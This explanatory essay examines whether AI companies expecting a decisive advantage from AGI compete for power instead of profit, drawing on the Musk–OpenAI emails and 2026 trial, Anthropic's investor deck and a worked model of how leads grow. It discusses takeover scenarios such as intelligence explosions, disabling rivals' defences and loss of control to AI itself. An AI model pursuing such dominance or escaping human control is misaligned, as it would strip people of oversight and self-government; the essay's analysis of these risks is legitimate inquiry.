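# Does expecting decisive advantage turn competition between AI companies into a contest over power?

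## What would it mean for an AI company to compete for power and not for profit?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people do. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek as companies that have said they intend to build it. Some industry leaders have also said that whoever builds it first could gain a lead nobody can close, or power over everyone else. If they believe this, they may not be competing the way companies usually do.

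Ordinary commercial rivalry has a limited downside. A phone maker that loses its customers loses income and may shrink, go bankrupt or sell its patents to the firm that beat it, but its owners and staff still live under the same laws as the winner. In a struggle for sovereignty, meaning final authority over a territory or a people, the loser becomes subject to the winner, who can then rewrite the laws, including the terms of the loser's surrender. A rivalry is a power contest, in the sense used here, if the parties value control over others for itself or fear a rival's control more than they fear lost income.

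### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI differ in some ways that matter for this question. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at a well-educated adult's breadth and depth of thinking, and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% using the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give people. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, lets each contributor define the term. It finds that most of the definitions share a core, which is a system that does valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range and with some autonomy. An example would be one system that can both draft a merger contract and debug a chip design without human direction.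 *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way, so matching a human cannot be the test of generality.

The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also included a financial condition in its definition of AGI. Besides outperforming humans, the systems would have to generate returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors, which a company could achieve without ruling anyone. The definition mattered because, under a clause between the two companies, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the clause's wording over the years and concluded that it appeared to end on April 27, 2026.

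AGI matters even less under weak definitions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people didn't really notice, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. AGI in that sense does not give anyone control of the world. Claims about dominance need either a stronger definition of AGI or the further step of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. A system that outdid every pharmaceutical laboratory at finding drugs, every military staff at planning a campaign and its own engineers at writing software would qualify as superintelligent, but a chess program would not, however well it played, because it does only one thing.

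Being early also helps in ordinary business, and economists call this a first-mover advantage. An online marketplace that opens first attracts buyers and sellers, and a later entrant has to spend heavily to lure both away. If the entrant fails, the only consequence is that its investors lose money.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book. The definition is not restricted to states. The critique notes that Bostrom counts individual humans, governments and computers as possible contenders, and that his model has them competing with one another from the start. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) gives the name "dominance doctrine"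 to the view that the first actor to build superintelligence would get such an advantage and could easily neutralise its opponents' defences. RAND's 2026 model describes a milder, purely economic version, in which followers can never catch up but do not become anyone's subjects.

Clear historical examples are hard to find. Bostrom offers one that he considers only vaguely analogous, the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Members of an online reading group on his book debated that case and the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires in the comments on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*. Twice, a few hundred Spaniards defeated an empire of millions, but disease and large numbers of local allies helped them, so it is unclear how much of the outcome was due to their technology. One commenter pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived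 losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941–42, and would probably have survived losing a few cities to nuclear bombs. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have used the bomb to dominate the world, a small group inside the project would have found it hard to do so. This last remark matters most for companies, because the people who build a decisive technology may not be the ones who command it.

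The last two terms come from the study of international relations. Anarchy there means that no authority stands above the parties to enforce their agreements, not that there is chaos. A court can settle a contract dispute between two firms and seize the loser's bank account, but no court can do the same for two states that fall out over an arms treaty. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, argued that wherever groups live side by side under anarchy, they fear being attacked, subjected, dominated or annihilated. They gather power to escape the power of others, which makes the others less secure and leads them to gather power too. Herz called this cycle the security dilemma and applied it to individuals, groups and their leaders as well as to states.

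*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the standard statement of the idea that the steps a state takes to make itself safer often leave other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts, cut off their trade or isolate their colonies, so it threatened them whatever the British intended. The problem is much smaller inside a country, because people can protect themselves in ways that don't threaten their neighbours, such as putting bars on their windows.

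### Motive, incentive and conduct

People who say that AI companies are fighting over power may be making any of three claims, often without distinguishing them. The motive claim is that the leaders want power. The incentive claim is that even leaders who do not want power must act as if they did, because they fear what a rival would do with it. The conduct claim is that the companies make choices that the pursuit of profit cannot explain. Each can be true while the other two are false, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

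A founder who wants to rule might find that the quickest way to power is also the most profitable way to run the business, which is to hire the best researchers, buy more chips and release the strongest product. His company would then behave exactly as a profit-seeking rival would, and its accounts would show nothing odd. The motive claim would be true, but the conduct claim would be false. If he also had no serious rival to fear, the incentive claim would be false too. Bostrom makes the related point that risk aversion, moral limits, internal disagreement and the cost of a takeover might keep a human organisation from using a decisive advantage it already holds. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to dictate to the world, though Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both argued for launching or threatening a first strike.

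The incentive claim does not depend on anyone being ambitious. Jervis describes states that are content with what they have but still reach for more, because no authority can guarantee their supplies or borders and because a friendly neighbour may have a different government tomorrow. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later essay on his article, the article's first essential argument is that states with fundamentally compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war. Jervis thinks this pressure varies with circumstances, whereas Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always under the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If Rosato is right, and if AI companies resemble great powers in the relevant way, the character of their leaders hardly matters. That resemblance is a large assumption, because companies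 have governments above them.

The incentive claim also doesn't require the feared outcome to be possible. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would let anyone disarm a nuclear power, because the attacker could never rehearse such a strike under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, disperse its weapons or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whether or not they are correct. Both can be right, since a chief executive who wrongly thinks a competitor is about to become unstoppable has the same reason to hurry as one who thinks so correctly.

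A company can also fear a rival without its conduct showing it. It may lack the money to act on its fear, or its investors may refuse to let it. More often, probably, fear and the pursuit of profit would lead it to do the same thing. Buying more computing capacity, for example, protects a company against domination and also lets it serve more customers, so an observer can infer little about the company's motive from the purchase.

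Conduct that profit cannot explain has many possible causes besides a struggle for power. Vanity, scientific curiosity, bad judgment and altruism all make people leave money on the table. OpenAI promised in its charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A profit-maximiser would not make such a promise and mean it. Neither would someone bent on ruling. So the conduct claim, even where it holds, needs a further question about direction: did the company give up money to get control, or give up money and control together? (A promise is also weaker evidence than an act, since OpenAI would have to pay for this one only if the trigger came.)

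### Three marks of a would-be sovereign

A company competing for power would differ from one competing for profit in three ways. It would prefer control to financial returns, treat a rival's success as a threat to its own freedom, and claim the authority to decide for people who are not its customers.

One way to test whether a company prefers control to financial return is to see what it does when it has to choose, for instance between an offer of more money and less say and an offer of less money and more say. Taking the second offer suggests that it prefers control, but doesn't settle the matter. Founders of ordinary firms often keep extra votes for themselves, and investors accept this because they expect the founder to make them richer. Control in such firms is a means to return. A company prefers control to return only if it gives up money for control without expecting to get that money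 back.

Whether a company sees a rival's success as a threat to its freedom depends on what it thinks would happen if it lost. Jervis writes that, at worst, cooperating while the other side cheats means losing sovereignty. He quotes the American advocates of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Someone worried about market share would not describe losing in those terms. One practical test is whether money could compensate the loser. A firm that expects to lose a market can sell itself to the winner, or buy the winner's shares, and come out fairly well. This would not protect a party that expects subjection, because the winner would decide afterwards whether to honour the shares.

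The fear also depends on who the rival is. Jervis writes that losing sovereignty is less harmful when the two sides have compatible ideologies or when the losers expect to prosper under the winner. This may be why OpenAI's charter limits its promise to a project with the right values, since coming second to such a project would be tolerable.

The claim to decide for people who are not customers is the most distinctive of the three marks. An ordinary business answers to its owners, its customers and the law. OpenAI states in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a trustee's obligation to put someone else's interests before its own, but most of humanity has never bought anything from OpenAI, and nobody appointed it trustee. The statement meets the mark only in part, because charities also act for people who never chose them, without ruling them. OpenAI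 also committed in the charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". A company would meet the mark in full if it decided, on its own authority and with no appeal, how people outside its business are to live.

Each trait has innocent explanations when it appears alone. A company that showed all three would be hard to describe as a mere business.

### Why a monopoly is not yet a sovereign

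Large companies already have a good deal of power, but most familiar forms of it fail these tests, so the distinction between profit and power still matters. Market power is the ability to charge more than a competitive market would allow. It can be very unpleasant for customers, but the company uses it to raise its return, and a customer who does without the product owes the company nothing. Political lobbying reaches beyond customers, since a weaker pollution rule affects everyone downwind, but by asking officials for a decision, a lobbyist accepts that it is theirs to make. The distinction is less clear where legislators grant whatever a company asks, and a company that could count on this indefinitely would be close to deciding for others itself.

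Monopoly profit is a very large return, but it leaves the company exposed to the state. Bostrom notes that a front-runner may be especially vulnerable to expropriation, taxation or a break-up under competition law. In the comments on KatjaGrace's post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. By his rough estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at ten thousand times it would have only a modest share of world output.

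Those figures are from 2014. The Daily Star reported that OpenAI raised $110 billion. A company with that much starts roughly a hundred times closer, although money raised is not an annual budget. Christiano allowed for one exception, a sudden change that most of the world did not foresee. If the capacity to do AI research abruptly became the resource that mattered most, he wrote, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly have 90% of them. Confiscation would then come too late, and a firm that had wanted only profit could still end up with a sovereign's power.

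## What have the founders said that the first to build AGI would gain?

Much of the best evidence is in emails that their writers never meant to publish. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued the company in 2024. The two sides submitted hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is an online collection of many of the emails in date order. OpenAI also published a selection to rebut Musk. Each side chose documents that helped its case, so the record is not a fair sample.

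### Keeping AGI away from Google

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought humanity almost definitely couldn't be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", though he did not explain why. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and whose staff would be paid like employees of a successful startup.

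A month later Altman proposed that the project build "the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". The five he had in mind were himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

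This is about as close as the founders' emails come to claiming the right to decide for people who are not customers. Five rich men alone would have decided how the world used the first AGI. Altman doesn't seem to have noticed any tension between this and individual empowerment. But most charities have a small board that decides such things, and he had promised in his first email to comply with all regulation, so the five would still have been subject to the law like anyone else.

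Musk worried most about DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. He first suggested naming the new organisation "Freemind", according to The Verge's list of the trial exhibits. He wanted the name to suggest AI that was freely available to all, the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule" approach. In February 2016, when Greg Brockman, another co-founder, asked him how much to offer new researchers, Musk told him to go higher. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote, adding that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

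That phrase was Musk's own summary of his rival's outlook, and he quoted nothing from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, to support it. It is also ambiguous, because the one mind could be a machine that rules everybody, including its makers, or one that lets its owners rule everybody else. Only the second would be a prize for the company that built it first, and the founders often didn't distinguish between the two.

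Two months later, Musk wrote in a draft comment for a *New York Times* reporter that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". He added, "That is why we created OpenAI." The reporter had asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said that the machines would always be subservient unless people really messed something up. So in 2016 at least one leader of a large AI laboratory was dismissing such fears.

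OpenAI's founders intended to share the benefits of AI, but not necessarily the science behind it. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the company's leading scientist, wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". In the meantime, he wrote, openness was useful for recruiting. Musk answered, "Yup". Brockman publicly expressed a milder version of the same reservation to *Wired* that March. Keeping the science private would leave OpenAI with much the same power that Musk feared in DeepMind's hands, and the safeguard would be the character of the people in charge.

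### The fight for control in 2017

By mid-2017 the founders had concluded that building AGI would take far more computing power than donations could buy. On July 12 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a memo saying he thought AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion in hardware. He wrote that OpenAI should go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to the designs of Cerebras, a chip startup. With enough money, he wrote, they had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". That is an ambitious goal and a different one from selling software, but Sutskever was also asking for money from Musk, who had most of it.

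Nine days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and set out three steps: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a company doing AI research and hardware from 2018, and then a "government project", with question marks in place of a date. He evidently did not assume that a private company would ultimately own AGI.

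*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) covers the next two months. The post argues against Musk throughout but reprints the emails. On August 11 an OpenAI program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called it "the triggering event" for the next step. Six weeks of bargaining followed. Musk wanted to be chief executive, and Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between him and the others, reported on September 4 that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50–60% of the equity. On one call, by OpenAI's account, he said that he didn't care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. Local News Matters, which covered the trial from the courtroom, reported that Brockman and Sutskever proposed a bare majority for Musk and 11% for each of themselves.

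The dispute then moved from shares to the board. In an email of September 13, Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". OpenAI's narrative quotes only the first half of that sentence. On paper, Musk's plan made his control temporary. The board would grow to 12 members, or more likely 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world", and he would then have a quarter of the votes, the least he said he would be comfortable with. If everyone else they had invited on to the board was truly against them, he added, "we should probably lose". His wealth manager registered the new company two days after the email.

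Sutskever and Brockman did not believe that Musk's control would be temporary. On September 20 they wrote to Musk and Altman that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they gave more weight to his insistence on being chief executive. He had insisted on the title so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he had told them he hated being a chief executive.

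Musk had reassured Sutskever and Brockman that they could always walk out. They answered that this would lose its force over time, because once the company was really on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual, and a resignation would stop nothing. Musk would therefore be giving up control just when it became most valuable, and only because he had once said he would. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make a believable promise because it will later gain by breaking it. Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that he was afraid Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared the fear, and that it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

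They also had doubts about Altman. They wrote that they had not been able to fully trust his judgments during the negotiation, because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and "How does it connect to your political goals?" They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and for not pressing the point about control because they thought that "our equity is good enough, so why worry?" In other words, they had been behaving like ordinary founders, and had come to think this was a mistake because of what they were trying to build.

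Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough." He said he would no longer fund OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying with it as a nonprofit. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

A founder who prefers control to money should turn down money that comes without control. Musk's opening demand doesn't show which he preferred, because he asked for a majority of the shares and the top job together. Later offers seem to be a better test. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019 and says that it offered him equity in it several times over the years, which he declined. But his refusals are weak evidence that he preferred control, because by then he thought the shares were worth little. In December 2018 he had put the probability of OpenAI staying relevant beside DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change in its execution and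 resources.

In January 2018, shortly before leaving OpenAI, Musk warned the others that "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance". OpenAI says he wanted to fold it into Tesla, his car company. Any chief executive fears being made irrelevant by a stronger competitor, but that is a much smaller fear than one mind ruling the world. Musk expressed both fears about Google within two years.

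Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to that warning by writing, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He argued that OpenAI should take a "better red than dead" attitude and not risk destroying the world to win a close race. The phrase is a Cold War slogan for people who would rather live under communism than die in a nuclear war. He evidently thought of losing as something like living under a regime he hadn't chosen, but he still preferred it to a reckless victory. OpenAI's charter, published that year, makes the same point more diplomatically by promising to stop competing with a suitable rival that gets close to AGI first.

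### What the trial added

Musk's suit came to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had "stolen a charity" by turning OpenAI into a business, and told the jury that AI "could kill us all" (Roytburg, 2026). He gave roughly the same reasons for founding OpenAI as he had in private ten years before. He said Google had all the money, computers and talent, and "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also testified that he had been open to a profit-making arm from the beginning, provided its profits were capped and it closed once somebody had "figured out" AGI. If that was the plan, AGI was never meant to be an asset for shareholders, which is hard to reconcile with his demand in 2017 for more than half the shares.

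Each camp accused the other of having wanted to control AGI. Brockman recalled a meeting at which Musk first seemed open to Altman as chief executive and then "said people needed to know he was in charge", according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). This agrees with what Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk in 2017, so Brockman did not invent the account for the trial.

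Brockman's private journal was more awkward for OpenAI. In August 2017, during the negotiation with Musk, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" In another entry he wrote that he could not see them turning OpenAI into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", and that Musk would be able to say, correctly, that they had not been honest with him. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reported that he also described his commitment to the nonprofit mission as "a lie". The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had written in January that such entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive". OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's side had picked the entries out of hundreds of pages of private reflection to make them look as bad as possible. Brockman, whose stake was by then worth close to $30 billion, testified that a billion dollars would have made all the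 "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile.

The journal is the clearest evidence in the founders' papers of an ordinary wish for money. Brockman wrote the line about a billion only weeks before he signed the letter about dictatorship. One explanation is that the letter was a pretext, and that he and Sutskever wanted Musk out so that they could have the for-profit to themselves. I'm reluctant to accept that, and what happened next gives some reason to doubt it.

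The letter put their main source of money at risk, and Musk did cut it off. They offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire if that would let them keep working with him, and they admitted they had thought too much about their shares. People looking for a pretext don't usually admit that, so it's more likely that Brockman wanted to be rich and was also afraid of what Musk might do with AGI.

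Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and Musk's expert witness, gave the trial's clearest statement of what the winner would gain. "Whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage," he said, and an increasingly big lead over everyone else, ABC News reported. He described a "winner-take-all" risk in which a handful of early companies would come to "control a majority of economic activity on the planet", according to Local News Matters. His forecast concerns economic dominance by a few firms and doesn't involve any of them governing people. The jury did not hear Russell's wider concerns about existential threats because the judge limited his testimony after OpenAI's lawyers objected, according to AIChief. Under cross-examination, he agreed that Musk would have the same financial incentives if his companies were also trying to build AGI.

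On May 18 the nine-person advisory jury took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. The court therefore never decided whether anyone had betrayed OpenAI's purpose or who had wanted to control AGI. Musk complained that the judge and jury had ruled only on "a calendar technicality", CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported, and he announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. An appeal by his AI company, xAI, reached that court in the summer, but it concerned a separate lawsuit over data-centre trade secrets, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

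### Anthropic's deck and the "god in a box"

Former OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Two years later, TechCrunch obtained documents that the company was using to raise money. "These models could begin to automate large portions of the economy," Anthropic told investors, in a passage that AIwire (2023) quoted from TechCrunch's report. Anthropic also said that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It had by then raised half of the $300 million it was seeking at a valuation of $4.1 billion. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years to take on OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries.

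This is the best-known promise of an unassailable lead, and it is narrower than people often make it sound. Anthropic wrote of "companies" in the plural, so it expected a small group to pull away together. The people who could not catch up were presumably other developers. There was nothing in the quoted passage about ruling anyone, and an investor could have read it as a claim about future market share. In the terms used earlier, it describes a decisive economic advantage and leaves open whether a strategic one would follow. (Whether the forecast came true is a separate matter.)

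In November 2026, Axios reported on an Anthropic slide, by then several years old, that had come to light in a court case and described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The newsletter Obsolete, a sharp critic of the AI companies, attributed the slide to Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, and gave its fuller wording. Kaplan had asked what the company's vision was for 5, 10 and 15 years ahead, with the phrase about the god in brackets and "(=infinity!?)" after the 15. It looks like a half-joking prompt for a discussion, so it is weak evidence of a plan. It is also unclear whether power would lie with whoever controlled the box or, if the box failed, with the "god" itself.

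Amodei responded on November 25 that he did not believe humanity should surrender its free will to AI systems, and that AI should be "governed by legitimate democratic processes". According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), he distinguished between handing over a task, such as driving a car or writing a program, and handing over political authority, and he argued that giving up democratic legitimacy would not be justified even if it led to better or safer decisions. However, he was answering a charge that machines would rule, and a company's executives could hold power themselves by controlling its machines.

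Amodei had come closer to addressing that problem in a September interview with CBS, which *Obsolete* quoted. Asked whether he would give the technology to the government, he said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. Asked whether he would hand over the company, he was less definite and spoke of "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance" that would take years to arrange. *Obsolete* concluded that he would never accept a fully subordinate position to any government, which goes beyond what he said. It is harder to answer the underlying complaint that he chose to build a technology he considered dangerous to everyone, while everyone else will have a say only later, if at all.

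Altman made a similar admission about companies the same month. In posts on X supporting Amodei's call to slow the pace of AI development, he named two great dangers, too much concentration of power and loss of control to the AI itself. The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way* quotes him as saying that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used an extraordinarily powerful AI to "impress their worldview onto everyone else". In 2015 he had named Google as the company to beat. By 2026 he was describing in general terms a danger that his own company was among the most likely to pose.

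Hassabis appears in these disputes mostly as someone others feared. *Obsolete* notes that he, Musk and Amodei have all cited Iain Banks's Culture novels as a guiding vision. In those books, humans live in freedom and plenty while godlike machines make the large decisions. Citing the novels proves little about anyone's intentions, but they would be an odd choice for someone who wants to rule, because no human rules the Culture.

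### How the companies explain themselves

OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It says it took on investors because it needed billions of dollars for computing, and refused to give Musk control because control by one person would have defeated the purpose. On this account, making a profit and building AGI first both serve the mission. Brockman testified that OpenAI's nonprofit now holds a stake worth as much as $200 billion, which makes it one of the richest charities in the world.

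Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it emphasized commercial products too much, according to *Fortune*. Amodei said the new company was mainly concerned with safety research, though even in 2021 he said he saw many opportunities for commercial value in it. Anthropic publishes a "constitution", a document setting out how its AI model, Claude, should behave. It instructs Claude not to help individuals or small groups gain illegitimate power, even at Anthropic's own request. As *Exame* points out, Anthropic concedes that writing down an intention doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

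Musk says he chose to make OpenAI a nonprofit "for the public good" when he could have started another business. Gonzalez Rogers was sceptical, remarking with the jury out of the room that despite the risks he described, he was creating a company "in the exact same space". Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept a handover of society to AI, and that the technology should give individuals more power to act. This is close to what Altman had told Musk in 2015. All of these companies say they want power spread widely, but the AI each proposes to build might concentrate it.

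### Fear, ambition and promises to investors

Fear of somebody else's power is by far the most common theme. Musk feared DeepMind and then China, Sutskever and Brockman feared Musk and DeepMind, and Altman and Amodei have more recently said they fear any single company having that power. Explicit promises to investors of a lead are rare in the public record, and Anthropic's deck is the clear example. Sutskever's July 2017 memo is a partial example, because he described an overwhelming advantage to a funder.

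Nobody in these documents says that he wants to rule the world. Altman's committee of five, Sutskever's hope of setting the initial conditions, and Musk's insistence on being in charge come closest. Each came with the justification that someone worse might otherwise have control. Musk wanted control of OpenAI partly to stop DeepMind, and OpenAI's other founders kept it from him for the same kind of reason. This fits the incentive claim better than the motive claim, since people who say they dislike concentrated power end up seeking it because they trust the alternatives less. The Next Web suggested, less generously, that Musk objects only to concentrated control by people other than himself, and it is hard to tell from the outside which explanation is right.

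The count could also mislead, because people readily admit to fearing a tyrant but hardly ever admit to wanting to be one. Statements of fear will therefore outnumber statements of a desire for power, whatever the speakers feel.

### Is it only sales talk?

A sceptic could say that the founders benefit from this talk, because an AI company that might rule the world is worth more than one that makes office software, and warning of a rival's dictatorship helps a founder raise money. The founders' own emails partly support this view. In December 2015, while editing OpenAI's public announcement, with its language about power that was not overly concentrated, Musk reminded Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool".

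The founders expressed more fear in private than in public, though, which suggests that it wasn't only for show. In public they spoke of distributing power, but in private they wrote of dictatorship, of one mind ruling the world and of extreme mental stress. Musk's email about DeepMind is especially hard to explain as a pitch, because he was the funder and was telling an employee to spend more of the money he had promised. The letter of September 2017 led to its writers losing their largest donor.

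The later statements deserve less trust because the people making them gave up nothing by doing so. Anthropic was seeking investment when it wrote its deck, and an investor who believed the forecast would pay more for the shares whether or not Anthropic believed it. Altman posted his warning while OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public and asking for federal rules, and the warning committed him to nothing. Amodei was answering a damaging news story. None of this shows that they were insincere, and Altman's worry matches what he told Musk privately eleven years earlier.

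The trial testimony is the weakest evidence. Musk was asking the court to remove OpenAI's leaders, undo its restructuring and return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm. None of that money would have gone to him, but he owned a competitor that he had valued at $250 billion in February, and it would have benefited from a badly weakened OpenAI. OpenAI had just as much reason to discredit Musk, and its lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes a milder remark that Altman made in 2024: "He's a competitor and we're doing well." Even Russell was charging Musk's side $5,000 an hour, although he had criticised the race to AGI long before he was paid to testify.

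Some of the trial evidence points to ordinary business rivalry. Musk and Zuckerberg, who had publicly disagreed about the dangers of AI, texted about possibly buying OpenAI together. Companies ordinarily bid for rivals they can't beat, and a bid makes sense only if courts and contracts will still bind the winner afterwards. But someone who feared what OpenAI might become could also want to buy it, at almost any price.

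## Could being first give a company lasting dominance?

Musk's fear of DeepMind and Anthropic's 2023 forecast of an uncatchable lead both assume that an advantage in AI can keep growing. Most technological leads shrink because competitors study the new product, hire away some of the people who made it and buy the same machines. They also spend less than the pioneer did because they already know what works. For the first company to stay ahead, AI would have to differ in some specific way from technologies like smartphones and steam engines.

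### How a lead might grow

The usual argument that it could is that AI can speed up AI research. A company whose systems write the code, run the experiments and pick the next ones would improve those systems faster, and the improved systems would then speed up the research further. In its full form, called recursive self-improvement, AI designs and builds its own successor. An intelligence explosion is a runaway burst of such improvement. Amadori and colleagues trace the dominance doctrine to the belief that, once this process starts, the leader's advantage can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that in a rapid intelligence explosion it was plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He thought months could separate roughly human-level systems from far more capable ones.

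Being first could also lead to dominance more slowly, through revenue. The company with the best model wins the most customers, spends the income on computing power, and uses that power to train and run a better model. Ordinary firms grow this way too, and it doesn't require AI that improves itself.

Neither process gives the leader power over other people unless the leader can also defeat their defences. Amadori and colleagues list the capabilities that believers expect from very advanced AI, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, huge coordinated drone swarms, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. A leader with all of these could stop every other AI project by force or the threat of force, which would make the lead permanent.

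### A three-month lead, worked through

Whether a lead of a few months could be decisive depends on how capability grows over time. Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart, neither copies the other, and a single number can measure capability.

If capability doubles every four months, a company with a three-month lead always has 2^(3/4), or about 1.68, times the capability of its follower. A score of 100 against 59 becomes 800 against 476 a year later. The difference in points grows, but the follower still reaches every level three months after the leader. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives four months as the doubling time for the length of task that AI models can reliably complete. The earlier doubling time was seven months, which would reduce the ratio to 1.35 for the same lead.

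Now suppose that capability grows in proportion to 1/(time left before the blow-up date), where the blow-up date is when the formula reaches infinity. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. With twelve months left, the next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three. Nothing real reaches infinity, so the formula can hold only until chips, electricity or something else runs short. When the leader has twelve months left, a follower three months behind has fifteen, so the leader is 15/12, or 1.25, times as capable. That ratio rises to 4 when the leader has one month left, and to 31 when it has a tenth of a month, about three days.

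So three months could be decisive in the second case but hardly in the first. This also assumes that the follower doesn't copy the leader. If the follower could reproduce each of the leader's systems within a month, the ratio would be 2 with one month left and 11 with a tenth of a month left. These gaps are much smaller than those without copying, but they still grow. To prevent a large gap near the end, the follower would have to copy within days.

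### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that in the second quarter its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores quality. In a March poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with a model called Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

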